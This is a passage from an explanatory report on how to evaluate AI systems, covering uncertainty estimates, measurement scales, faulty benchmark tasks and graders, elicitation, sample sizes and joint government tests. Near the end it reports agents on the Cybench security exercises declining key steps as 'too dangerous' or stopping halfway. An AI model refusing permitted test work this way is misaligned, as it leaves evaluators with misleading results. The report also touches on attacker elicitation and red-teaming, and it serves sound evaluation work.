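Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested the distinction on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares three ways of calculating the uncertainty of GPQA-Diamond scores.

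The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. A second method, which uses repeated trials without fitting a statistical model, gave narrower valid intervals for both. A third, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so there may be good evidence that one is better on these questions but not that it is better on similar ones.

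A GLMM estimates the chance of success from characteristics of the language model and the item. A simple version is:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = overall level + effect of the language model + effect of the item

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which can take any value, while *p* has to stay between 0 and 1. "Mixed" means that some effects are fixed, usually those of the language models being compared, and others are random draws from a population, usually those of the items. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) writes out a GLMM for yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with fixed effects for the language models and the questions and a random effect for each paper.

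Such a model estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. In NIST's study, GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the 22 language models than its physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. The questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for language models, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

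The statistical model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, word problems about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the arguments, their results varied less between questions, but they were less consistent on each one. Repeated trials would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the arguments than for the tables.

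The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. A typical GLMM assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, that item difficulties follow a bell curve, and that repeated attempts at an item are independent. The simple version above also assumes that the relative difficulty of items is the same for every language model. The bank's example violates the bell-curve assumption because its questions fall into two groups. NIST claims good results only for GLMMs that are "well specified", and notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. An evaluator who can't do so would be safer using the second method and accepting slightly wider intervals.

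### Average, best and worst results

So far the measurand has been average performance, the chance that one attempt at a random item succeeds. Other users need the best or the worst of several attempts. The table gives all three for the bank's chatbot and two invented rivals with the same average. "Best of five" is the share of questions answered correctly at least once in five independent attempts, and "worst of five" is the share answered correctly all five times.

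| Chance of success on each question | Average | Best of five | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half, 0.5 on half | 70% | 98% | 31% |
| 0.7 on all | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 1 on 70%, 0 on 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

For the first row, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1⁵ on an easy question and 1 − 0.5⁵ on a hard one, which average 98%. The chance of five successes is 0.9⁵ on an easy question and 0.5⁵ on a hard one, which average 31%.

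Best of five is a sensible quantity to measure if someone can easily recognize a right answer, as when a programmer has a set of checks that reject faulty code. It is also relevant when an attacker can try five times to get dangerous instructions and needs to succeed only once. It would mislead the bank, whose customers ask once and can't tell whether the answer is right. The bank might care about worst of five if many customers ask the same question and a single wrong answer could lead to a complaint.

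A system can do worse than its worst result in five attempts. Results on a random sample of ordinary questions are weak evidence of how it handles inputs deliberately designed to make it fail. If a chatbot makes no serious mistake in 1,000 random conversations, the bank can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes in such conversations is below 0.3%, but that figure doesn't apply when someone is searching for a conversation that makes the chatbot fail.

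### Whether ten points always mean the same thing

If one chatbot improves from 50% to 60% on the bank's 200 questions and another improves from 89% to 99%, both answer 20 more questions correctly. But the first chatbot's errors fall from 100 to 80, while the second's fall from 22 to 2, so equal gains in score may not mean equal gains in ability.

The comparisons a score supports depend on its type of scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales from measurement theory. Leaderboard ranks are ordinal, so they show which model is better but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model uses twice as much energy as another. Accuracy is on a ratio scale if it only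 counts correct answers on one test, but it may be no more than ordinal as a measure of ability.

One proposal is to convert accuracy into an interval scale with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest is the Rasch model:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − β

Here θ is the system's ability and β is the item's difficulty. If all the items are equally difficult, an improvement in score from 50% to 60% corresponds to an increase of 0.41 in θ, and one from 89% to 99% to an increase of 2.50, about six times as much. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), emphasizes that β cancels out when two systems attempt the same item, so the difference in ability is the same whichever item the evaluator uses. This would let evaluators compare systems that had taken different sets of calibrated items.

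These advantages exist only if the Rasch model fits. If some items separate strong from weak systems more sharply than others, β no longer cancels. Followers of Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician who developed the model, would discard those items, while other psychometricians would add a parameter for them. Even a good fit doesn't prove that equal intervals on the scale are equal differences in ability. Someone could stretch the ability scale, adjust the curve to match, and predict the same answers, so the choice of log-odds is partly a convention.

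Perrier also doubts that a single scale of capability always exists. Suppose that three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on writing; B, C, A on coding; and C, A, B on translation. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so "more capable on most tasks" can't put them in order. Averaging the scores would usually produce a ranking, but that ranking would depend on how much weight each task gets.

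The bank may not need to resolve this. If every wrong answer costs it about the same, 20 fewer errors are worth about the same anywhere on the scale. The problem matters more to someone who claims that AI progress is speeding up, since the same results could show progress speeding up in log-odds and slowing down in percentage points.

### When a result expires

The rod will probably be almost the same length at 20 °C next year. The chatbot's 70% will still correctly record how it did on the test, but it may no longer be a good estimate of the chatbot's accuracy. Perrier notes that the usual idea of measurement reliability assumes the object stays the same between measurements, and AI systems often don't.

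The vendor might replace the underlying model, or the bank might give the chatbot new documents. The surroundings can also change while the system stays the same. If the bank raises its fee for early repayment, an answer that was correct in the test becomes wrong. A rise in interest rates could bring more questions about missed payments, so that the 200 questions no longer represent what customers ask. Attackers may learn new ways around the safeguards.

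The test can change too. Its items may leak into training data, or a provider may update the language model used as a grader, which changes the measuring instrument. Truong and Koyejo add that new releases can make calibrations less reliable, because AI abilities can change far more between versions than human abilities do between exams. JCGM requires a traceable result to specify when its reference was used for calibration, and an AI score needs a date for the same reason.

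A list of the changes that make a result out of date, such as a new model version, a new policy or a clear shift in the topics customers raise, would be more useful than a fixed period of validity, because no single period would suit every system. The bank could also run the same small set of items every week and repeat the full test when the results change. Because the items stay the same, this check would miss changes in what customers ask, so the bank would also need to sample real conversations.

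Official bodies increasingly recommend this sort of follow-up. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* presents continuous assurance, not just a check before adoption, as one of five principles from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's metrology institute. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, describes a growing need to monitor systems in real-world settings to complement testing before release.

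### The dispute over metrology

Some researchers think physical measurement is the wrong model for AI evaluation. Wallach and colleagues, for example, treat evaluation as a problem of social science measurement. Whether a sentence is demeaning depends partly on whose judgment counts, while a rod's length doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Perrier notes that we have no rule for combining two models' capabilities. Lengths add up when two rods are laid end to end, and rules like this helped to justify assigning numbers to lengths.

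Units and decimal places may make disputed choices look like settled facts. Schwartz and colleagues warn of a "fallacy of objectivity" when benchmarks represent complex human and social phenomena mathematically. Five of them work at NPL, so this criticism comes partly from within metrology.

Defenders can reply that modern metrology is broader than this suggests. JCGM includes a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five in its vocabulary, and it accepts essentially computational measurements in its 2023 guide. A social science definition also leaves metrologists' questions open. Once Wallach and colleagues have listed the patterns that make text demeaning, someone still has to find out whether two readers would count them the same way and how much the total would change with another sample of text.

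This reply has limits. JCGM accepts pain ratings only as an ordinal quantity and says that differences and ratios between such quantities have no physical meaning, which casts doubt on averaging them. The term "definitional uncertainty" fits managers' disagreement about whether productivity means speed or quality, but metrology has no procedure for settling that disagreement, and the methods for discussing it come from social science.

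Perrier would combine the two approaches, using metrology for physical quantities such as a chip's energy use and psychometrics for behavior. This division is reasonable for choosing instruments, but measuring behavior also requires some metrology. The bank needs social science to decide what counts as a good answer about mortgages. To know whether a three-point improvement is real, it also needs to state which quantity the score estimates and calculate a standard error.

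NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement plans to work on methods for defining what is being measured and for quantifying uncertainty. The definitions will probably take longer, because the basic formulas for uncertainty already exist, but people haven't agreed on what "safe" or "productive" means.

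## Developing the test method

Once a team has a definition and knows which quantity it wants to estimate, it can develop the method. The bank with the mortgage chatbot can do much of its testing with a list of questions. The software company with the two coding assistants needs a different method, because it wants to know how long programmers spend correcting each assistant's code, and it can't measure that with a list of questions.

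### Choosing the type of test

The UK's AI Security Institute uses four main types of test, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Each type suits a different sort of definition.

| Type | What happens | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Every model answers the same questions, and software usually scores the answers | Knowledge, and short problems whose answers experts agree on | People seldom use AI this way |
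| Agent tasks | A model with tools works through many steps, and a program checks the result | Whether a system can finish a job alone | The tasks are hard to build and check |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists probe the system, often for weaknesses that nobody has listed | Whether a particular failure can happen | It covers few topics, usually once each |
| Trial with human users | One group does a task with the AI system and another does it without | How much the system changes what people can do | It is slow and expensive |

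If the software company defines productivity as time per assigned task, it needs a trial that randomly assigns its own programmers to work with or without the assistant, so that the faster programmers don't all end up with it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026). The remedies they collected for the difficulties of running trials include shared libraries of standard tasks and careful records of software versions. Agent tasks are enough to check the code the assistants write for security flaws.

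Some methods fall between these types. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes one that AISI developed as a cheaper substitute for trials with scientists. The model writes detailed instructions for a laboratory job, such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide, and another language model grades them using a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) from experts. This resembles real use more than a quiz does. But most laboratory work involves finding out why an experiment failed, which written instructions don't test, so it is unclear whether a high score means that the model would help someone in a laboratory.

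Because trials take weeks, UK AISI starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run, and moves on to slower methods if the results are worrying or surprising. This saves a lot of work, but a misleadingly low score on the quick test could end the investigation. AISI lists it as an open question how well the quick tests can substitute for the slow ones.

### Writing and checking test items

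*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for agent tasks. The first, task validity, is that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader passes a system if and only if it has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

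τ-bench is a benchmark that simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should look up the rules and refuse. On these tasks, the grader checked only that the booking records hadn't changed. An agent that did nothing therefore passed all of them and scored 38%, while an agent that used GPT-4o scored 35%.

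Running a do-nothing agent takes a few minutes. Several other checks are nearly as cheap:

- **Submit a correct solution.** If it fails, the task or the grader is broken.
- **Submit a correct solution with one piece missing.** It should fail. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 36 of 106 tasks in a coding benchmark called DeepSWE gave full marks to a fix with a piece cut out.
- **Submit a correct solution in a different form.** It should pass, whether the difference is a paraphrase or another route to the same result.
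- **Look at odd results in a pilot run.** If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

A more laborious check is to have somebody do the task from the instructions alone. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used this check in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* while repairing SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks from real software projects. In one task, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Engineers added the missing requirement to the instructions. Another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair was accepted only if that solution passed. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours per task.

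The same idea works for the bank's questions. Two mortgage advisers could answer each question without seeing the answer key. If they disagree with each other or with the key, either the question is ambiguous or at least one answer is wrong, and the bank should find out which before it scores a chatbot.

Language models can now do much of the searching for errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) distinguishes audits that read only the task and its grader from audits that also examine what agents did. Only the second kind reveals some faults, such as a grader that rejects a correct result because its parts are in a different order. A person still needs to check the models' findings. In an audit reported in *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the tasks that the tool flagged were repaired, and it flagged 71% of the tasks that needed repair. These figures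 overstate the tool's accuracy because it had helped to decide what to repair.

### How often agent benchmarks are wrong

Several teams have recently measured how many tasks or verdicts in well-known agent benchmarks are faulty.

| Benchmark | What the team checked | Share with a fault | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | About 30% | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 tasks | 31% | Buchanan and colleagues |
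| Agents' Last Exam | 82 tasks | 33% | *Veritas* |
| DeepSWE | 106 tasks | 34% | *Veritas* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks | 9% | *Veritas* |
| Five computer-use benchmarks | 150 "fail" verdicts | 15% | Dong and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The last one comes from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed recorded attempts at web and desktop tasks. It found that 10.7% of the failures were really successes that the grader had rejected, and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. With 150 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the total is 10.4% to 22.0%. Because the study looked only at failures, it doesn't measure how often the graders passed bad work.

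The number of faulty tasks also depends on what counts as a fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* bases the 30% estimate for SWE-Bench Pro on an automated review that found 27% of the tasks broken and a review by engineers that found 34%. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the same tasks (66%), but in 223 of these they changed only the grading files, for example so that a script ran just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The original files probably graded solutions to many of those 223 tasks correctly most of the time.

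An earlier audit found a much higher rate of flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks from that benchmark. OpenAI had picked those 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks. But even if the other 362 had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, although three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released it.

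Flaws like these matter more as systems improve. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible. If an agent fails 60 tasks, only 5 of the failures are caused by impossible tasks. If a much better agent fails 6, almost all of them are, and a developer who studies those failures to improve the agent will waste time.

Flaws in a test distort rankings less than scores. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, some agents gained more than 10 points and the two weakest lost a little, but the order of the 19 agents barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.96, and no agent moved more than three places). A buyer who wanted the best agent could therefore have used the flawed version, but it was not accurate enough for someone who needed to know whether an agent completes at least 70% of such tasks.

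Tasks need to be checked repeatedly, because those that rely on websites or other people's software break when those change. Buchanan and colleagues found this fault in 43% of the tasks they repaired. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. A benchmark therefore needs maintenance and version numbers, like other software, and each score should be reported with the benchmark version used.

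### Keeping the answers out of training data

Published test items can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a task's description and the exact code fix when given only the task's ID.

Contamination can also hide flaws in a test. One task's hidden tests required a setting, "edit_only", that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 included it anyway, because it had memorized from the project's release notes that a later version introduced the setting. A programmer who hadn't seen those notes would probably have failed. When the instructions leave out something the grader requires, the item comes close to testing whether a model has seen the answer, so models that have seen more answers will appear to be better at programming.

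Test developers can partly protect against their test items ending up in training data. They can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file so that AI companies can find the files and filter them out, but this works only if the companies do the filtering. They can also lock the files with a password or keep adding items that didn't exist when a model was trained. The strongest protection is to write original items and never publish them. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST's new evaluation program holds back its data in this way, starting with image analysis.

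Keeping a test private makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in the table above because they could read the tasks. The developers of a private test have to do all that checking themselves, and readers have to trust that they did. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of items and let a few independent experts examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

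### Choosing a baseline

A score of 70% means little without something to compare it with. The chatbot is worse for customers if the bank's call-center staff answer 90% of the same questions correctly, but it may be an improvement if they answer only 65%.

AISI sets baselines for all its tests, using people or other models. Which people to use depends on the objective. An institute should compare a model with amateurs to find out whether it could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, and with specialists to find out whether it could replace one. The evaluators must also decide how long people get, whether they can search the web and whether they have a reason to try hard, because a model can more easily outperform people who are tired, rushed or offline.

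Evaluators often forget that human baselines have sampling error too. If only four employees take the bank's test, one unusually good adviser could raise the average by several points. The do-nothing agent is also a useful baseline. It scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, so an agent that scores 35% has done worse than one that takes no action.

### Choosing and checking a grader

A program can grade an answer by comparing it with a key, running tests on code or checking what has changed in a database. It will give the same verdict every time, but it is only as good as its rules. In WebArena, whose graders partly match text and web addresses, Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 "fail" verdicts were wrong. They found no errors in 24 such verdicts from WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in business software. (With so few cases, its true error rate could still be above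 10%.)

Language models can grade free text, where no program could list every acceptable answer, but they are less consistent than programs. *Veritas* reports that the language model that grades answers in the MCP-Atlas benchmark changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47.

People therefore have to check the grader. A sound procedure for the bank would be:

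1. Draw a random sample of answers from every chatbot in the comparison, including answers that the grader passed and answers that it failed.
2. Have two mortgage advisers grade them independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Measure how often the advisers agree with each other. If they often disagree, the rubric is too vague for anyone to apply.
4. Compare the grader with the advisers, separately for passes and failures and for each chatbot.
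5. Fix the rubric, then repeat the check on new answers.

Suppose the grader passes 60% of a chatbot's answers, and the advisers find that 10% of the passed answers are wrong and 20% of the failed ones are right. The best estimate of the chatbot's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but they might not for another chatbot, so each chatbot needs its own check. NAAIMES suggests prediction-powered inference, a more general way of using a few human grades to correct many automatic ones. *Skewed Score* offers a statistical model that estimates a grader's biases while comparing the systems.

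The petunia task shows why the check is worth doing. The automatic grader judged 86% of one model's answers good enough to work. AISI then gave experts a small sample of answers that the grader had approved across several models, and the experts marked down more than 70% of them. The main reason was that the rubric required the instructions to name the piece of DNA that would carry the new gene, and the grader kept accepting a generic description. Pencharz and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer and took the median, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct for a grader that is consistently too lenient.

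Simple grading methods can work better than elaborate ones. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found that giving the grader a single rubric cut its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than splitting up the criteria or having software optimize the instructions did. In several cases the simple method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, for less than a thousandth of the time and money. Grading criteria one by one can still be useful, as in the measles chatbot example, because it shows which requirement the system failed.

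The choice of grader can also change what the test measures. NAAIMES also warns about the drift toward qualities that software can score, which can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the chatbot's explanations are correct and clear. Software can easily check an interest rate, but the advisers disagree about which explanations are clear. Each time the team reviews its items, it drops the ones with unreliable grades. After a few rounds, nearly all the remaining items are about numbers, so the grades are very consistent but the test hardly measures clarity.

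Similarly, during the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks whose tests were too weak, and discarded 33 of them because their engineers didn't write new tests. Discarding the tasks was a defensible way to get accurate scores, but if software that is hard to test is also harder to write, it made the benchmark slightly easier and less representative.

### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on how evaluators set the model up. This setup, called elicitation, can include rewriting the instructions, giving the model a web browser or a way to run code, letting it produce several answers and choose the best, or having copies of the model criticize one another. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

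The right amount of elicitation depends on what the test is for. The bank wants to know what its customers will get, so it should test the chatbot exactly as it will run, with ordinary and sometimes badly worded questions. If an engineer spends a week perfecting the wording of each question, the score will be too high for the bank's purpose. A government institute that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs more elicitation. Real attackers may spend months finding the best setup, and a test that uses the default one could miss an ability that the model has.

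AISI also has to decide what kind of attacker to test for. A teenager with a laptop can try a few prompts, while a well-funded criminal group can build custom tools and run many copies of the model at once. AISI therefore treats the attacker's skill, knowledge and computing budget as part of the experiment. A result such as "the model failed with up to ten hours of expert effort" is more useful than "the model can't do it", because readers can judge whether an attacker would put in more effort.

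### Separate items for tuning and for the final score

Elicitation involves trying many setups and keeping the best, which can inflate the reported score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and with every prompt the model has a 70% chance of getting each question right. The best of the 20 will typically score around 78% by luck alone. Reporting that number would overstate the model's accuracy by about eight points, because the same prompt would score about 70% on new questions.

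NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, the network recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap:

- **Exploratory set:** a handful of items, perhaps two to five, for trying things out by hand and reading what the model does.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, tools and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the items, for the final score. The evaluators shouldn't look at these while they are tuning.

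The percentages are only a starting point, because the number of items in each set is what matters. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so an evaluation set of 20–30% would contain between 18 and 27, too few to distinguish agents unless they perform very differently. With a pool of 10,000 questions, the other 70% would be 7,000 questions, more than anyone needs to choose a prompt.

A grader can also overfit to the examples used to develop it. If a team adjusts its rubric until the grader agrees with experts on 50 answers, that agreement is no longer good evidence that the grader is accurate, and the team needs to check it on new answers. Evaluators should also record the setups they rejected, because readers should be more suspicious of a prompt's tuning score if it was chosen over 40 alternatives than if it was chosen over one.

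### How many items to use

To choose the number of items, an evaluator first decides on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the bank wants to distinguish a chatbot with 75% accuracy from one with 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference (the power).

A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that limit 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If each chatbot answers its own separate set of questions, once each, setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of items gives:

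*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. With 0.75 and 0.70, the term in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.21 = 0.3975, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 questions for each chatbot. With 200 questions each, the bank would have about a 20% chance of detecting the difference.

The bank can do much better by giving both chatbots the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to show which is better. What matters is *b*, the share that only the first chatbot gets right, and *c*, the share that only the second gets right:

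*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] ÷ (*b* − *c*)²

If only the first succeeds on 10% of the questions and only the second succeeds on another 5%, the difference is still five points. The term in square brackets is 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475, so *n* is 7.84 × 0.1475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 460 questions in all. Separate sets would take 2,500.

The saving depends on how similar the chatbots are. If their successes were unrelated, *b* would be 0.75 × 0.30 = 22.5% and *c* would be 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5%, and the formula would give 1,250 again. The bank won't know *b* and *c* beforehand, so it should estimate them in a pilot run and allow a margin for error.

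Repeated attempts can also reduce the number of questions needed, if the chatbots are inconsistent. In the earlier example, the two chatbots had chances of success of 0.9 and 0.95 on easy questions and 0.5 and 0.55 on hard ones. The bank would need about 1,000 questions with one attempt at each shared question, but only about 200 with five attempts.

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Detecting a one-point lead would take tens of thousands, which is one reason to ask first whether a lead that small would change anyone's decision. If the evaluator also has to tune the setup, the 460 questions must all be in the evaluation set. If that set is 30% of the total, the evaluator needs more than 1,500 questions.

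### When identical conditions are unfair

A good protocol should make systems comparable, resemble real use and cost no more than the result is worth. These aims often conflict.

Comparing two models with exactly the same prompt can mislead. In an invented example, the prompt says "Reply with a single letter and nothing else." Model A works through each problem privately before it replies, so the instruction doesn't hurt its score. Model B does its working in the reply, which the instruction forbids. A scores 80% and B scores 62%. If the evaluator lets B write out its working and put the letter at the end, B scores 79%. Most of the original gap came from forbidding written working.

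NAAIMES resolves this by separating how the models produce answers from how graders score them. The scoring should always be the same for every model. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, prompts and settings can differ, and it is fairer to give each model the same amount of tuning than the same wording. But if the bank's software accepts only a single letter, every model should get the identical prompt, and B's 62% is what the bank would get.

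Time limits can also affect how agents compare. An agent's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, so Truong and Koyejo treat the model and harness together as the thing being tested. Buchanan and colleagues compared harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.4, on Terminal-Bench and found a gap of 20 percentage points under the standard time limits. The gap disappeared when they allowed more time, because the agent with the slower harness could do the tasks but not within the standard limits. The gap therefore matters to someone who needs answers quickly, but not to someone who can leave an agent to work overnight.

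Evaluators usually save money by giving up realism. The software company would learn far more about productivity from a month-long trial with 40 programmers than from a coding benchmark, but the trial might cost more than the assistants. The company could run the benchmark first, drop an assistant that does very badly, and use a smaller trial to make the remaining choice. If both assistants do well on the benchmark, the company can run the trial, or it can buy the cheaper assistant and measure how long tasks take for the programmers who get it first.

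## Running the tests

The bank now has its questions, answer key, grader and settings. It still has to ask the mortgage chatbot each of the 200 questions five times and collect the 1,000 answers without changing what the test measures. Much of this is routine technical work, but small differences in how it is done can have large effects. Two government institutes ran the same public test on the same model and got scores 6.5 points apart.

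### From protocol to full run

Evaluators first specify exactly what they will run. NAAIMES recommends that they record the model's version, the company that serves it, the version of the evaluation code and every setting. The serving company matters because two providers can offer the same model with different abilities. One may accept only shorter texts, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero doesn't make its answers fully repeatable, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

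The next step is a trial run on a few items. It should confirm that answers arrive complete, the software saves the logs and the grader can read the answers. If the model scores far below its published results, the provider may be serving a degraded copy. NAAIMES suggests alternating small and larger runs until the setup works, and only then paying for the full run.

During the full run, the software should log every model input and output, along with the grader's inputs and verdicts. Each log needs a label identifying it as a debugging run or the final run, or someone may later average their results together.

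The evaluators then read a sample of the logs, correct any faults and decide what to rerun. They should rerun every attempt that a fault affected, whatever its score. Suppose a server error ends 60 of the bank's 1,000 attempts at random, and the software scores them as wrong answers. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time will then score about 66%, and rerunning those attempts will bring it back to about 70%. Excluding those 60 attempts from the score would also work here, but not if long, difficult questions caused most of the errors.

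Rerunning the questions a chatbot got wrong, to double-check them, is a mistake. In the earlier example, the chatbot had a 90% chance of success on half the questions and 50% on the rest. It would typically give 50 wrong answers to the easy questions and 250 to the hard ones. A second try would turn about 170 of these into right answers and raise the score from 70% to 87%, though the chatbot hadn't improved.

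### Joint tests by government institutes

The 6.5-point gap comes from the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as NAAIMES was then called. In October and November 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They used GSM8K, a set of math problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text.

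| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 score | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with written reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the US used the same eight, but the scores still differed. The institutes had to share their code and logs to trace this to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it allowed the model to write. The US institute's reported uncertainty of half a point didn't cover this kind of error, which would have been very hard to find without the other institutes' logs.

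The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0 to see how much the wording mattered, and the US team spent extra time improving its own. Debugging would not remove the resulting difference in their scores.

A later exercise, which AISI reported in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The aim was again to learn about testing methods more than about the models. By July 2026, AISI and CAISI were jointly assessing a specific new model, Kimi K3, which they found trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

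### Chatbots and voting rules

The choice of interface can lead to a dispute about a test's result, as it did with an October 2026 test of chatbots' answers about voting. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a study of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

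In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing someone to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. A developer interface lets other people's software use the model, often without all the features of the consumer app. These differences could matter a great deal for voting questions. Anthropic explains that Claude doesn't automatically know about events after its training data ends but can find current information when web search is on. The app can also show a banner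 that sends users to a nonpartisan voting guide.

The testers replied that they got comparable results on the web interface. If so, Anthropic's objection explains little of Claude's error rate, since the web interface is much closer to what voters use. The testers could settle the disagreement by putting the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates.

In the study, 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is the chatbot's behavior, but an error or a blank could come from the connection or the testing software. Researchers would need to use the logs to separate refusals from errors and blanks before concluding that chatbots refuse Spanish speakers more often.

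### What transcripts show

An average score counts all failures alike, whatever caused them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AISI, CAISI and several other organizations, gives an example from Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security exercises. The researchers ran each exercise ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low. The transcripts, or full records of the attempts, showed that agents had sometimes declined to take key steps as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

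The paper's seven steps are to define the purpose, organize the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is a program or language model that searches logs for a pattern. The team's first one looked for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and missed refusals that used other wording. For the second, they had a language model sort transcripts into four categories:

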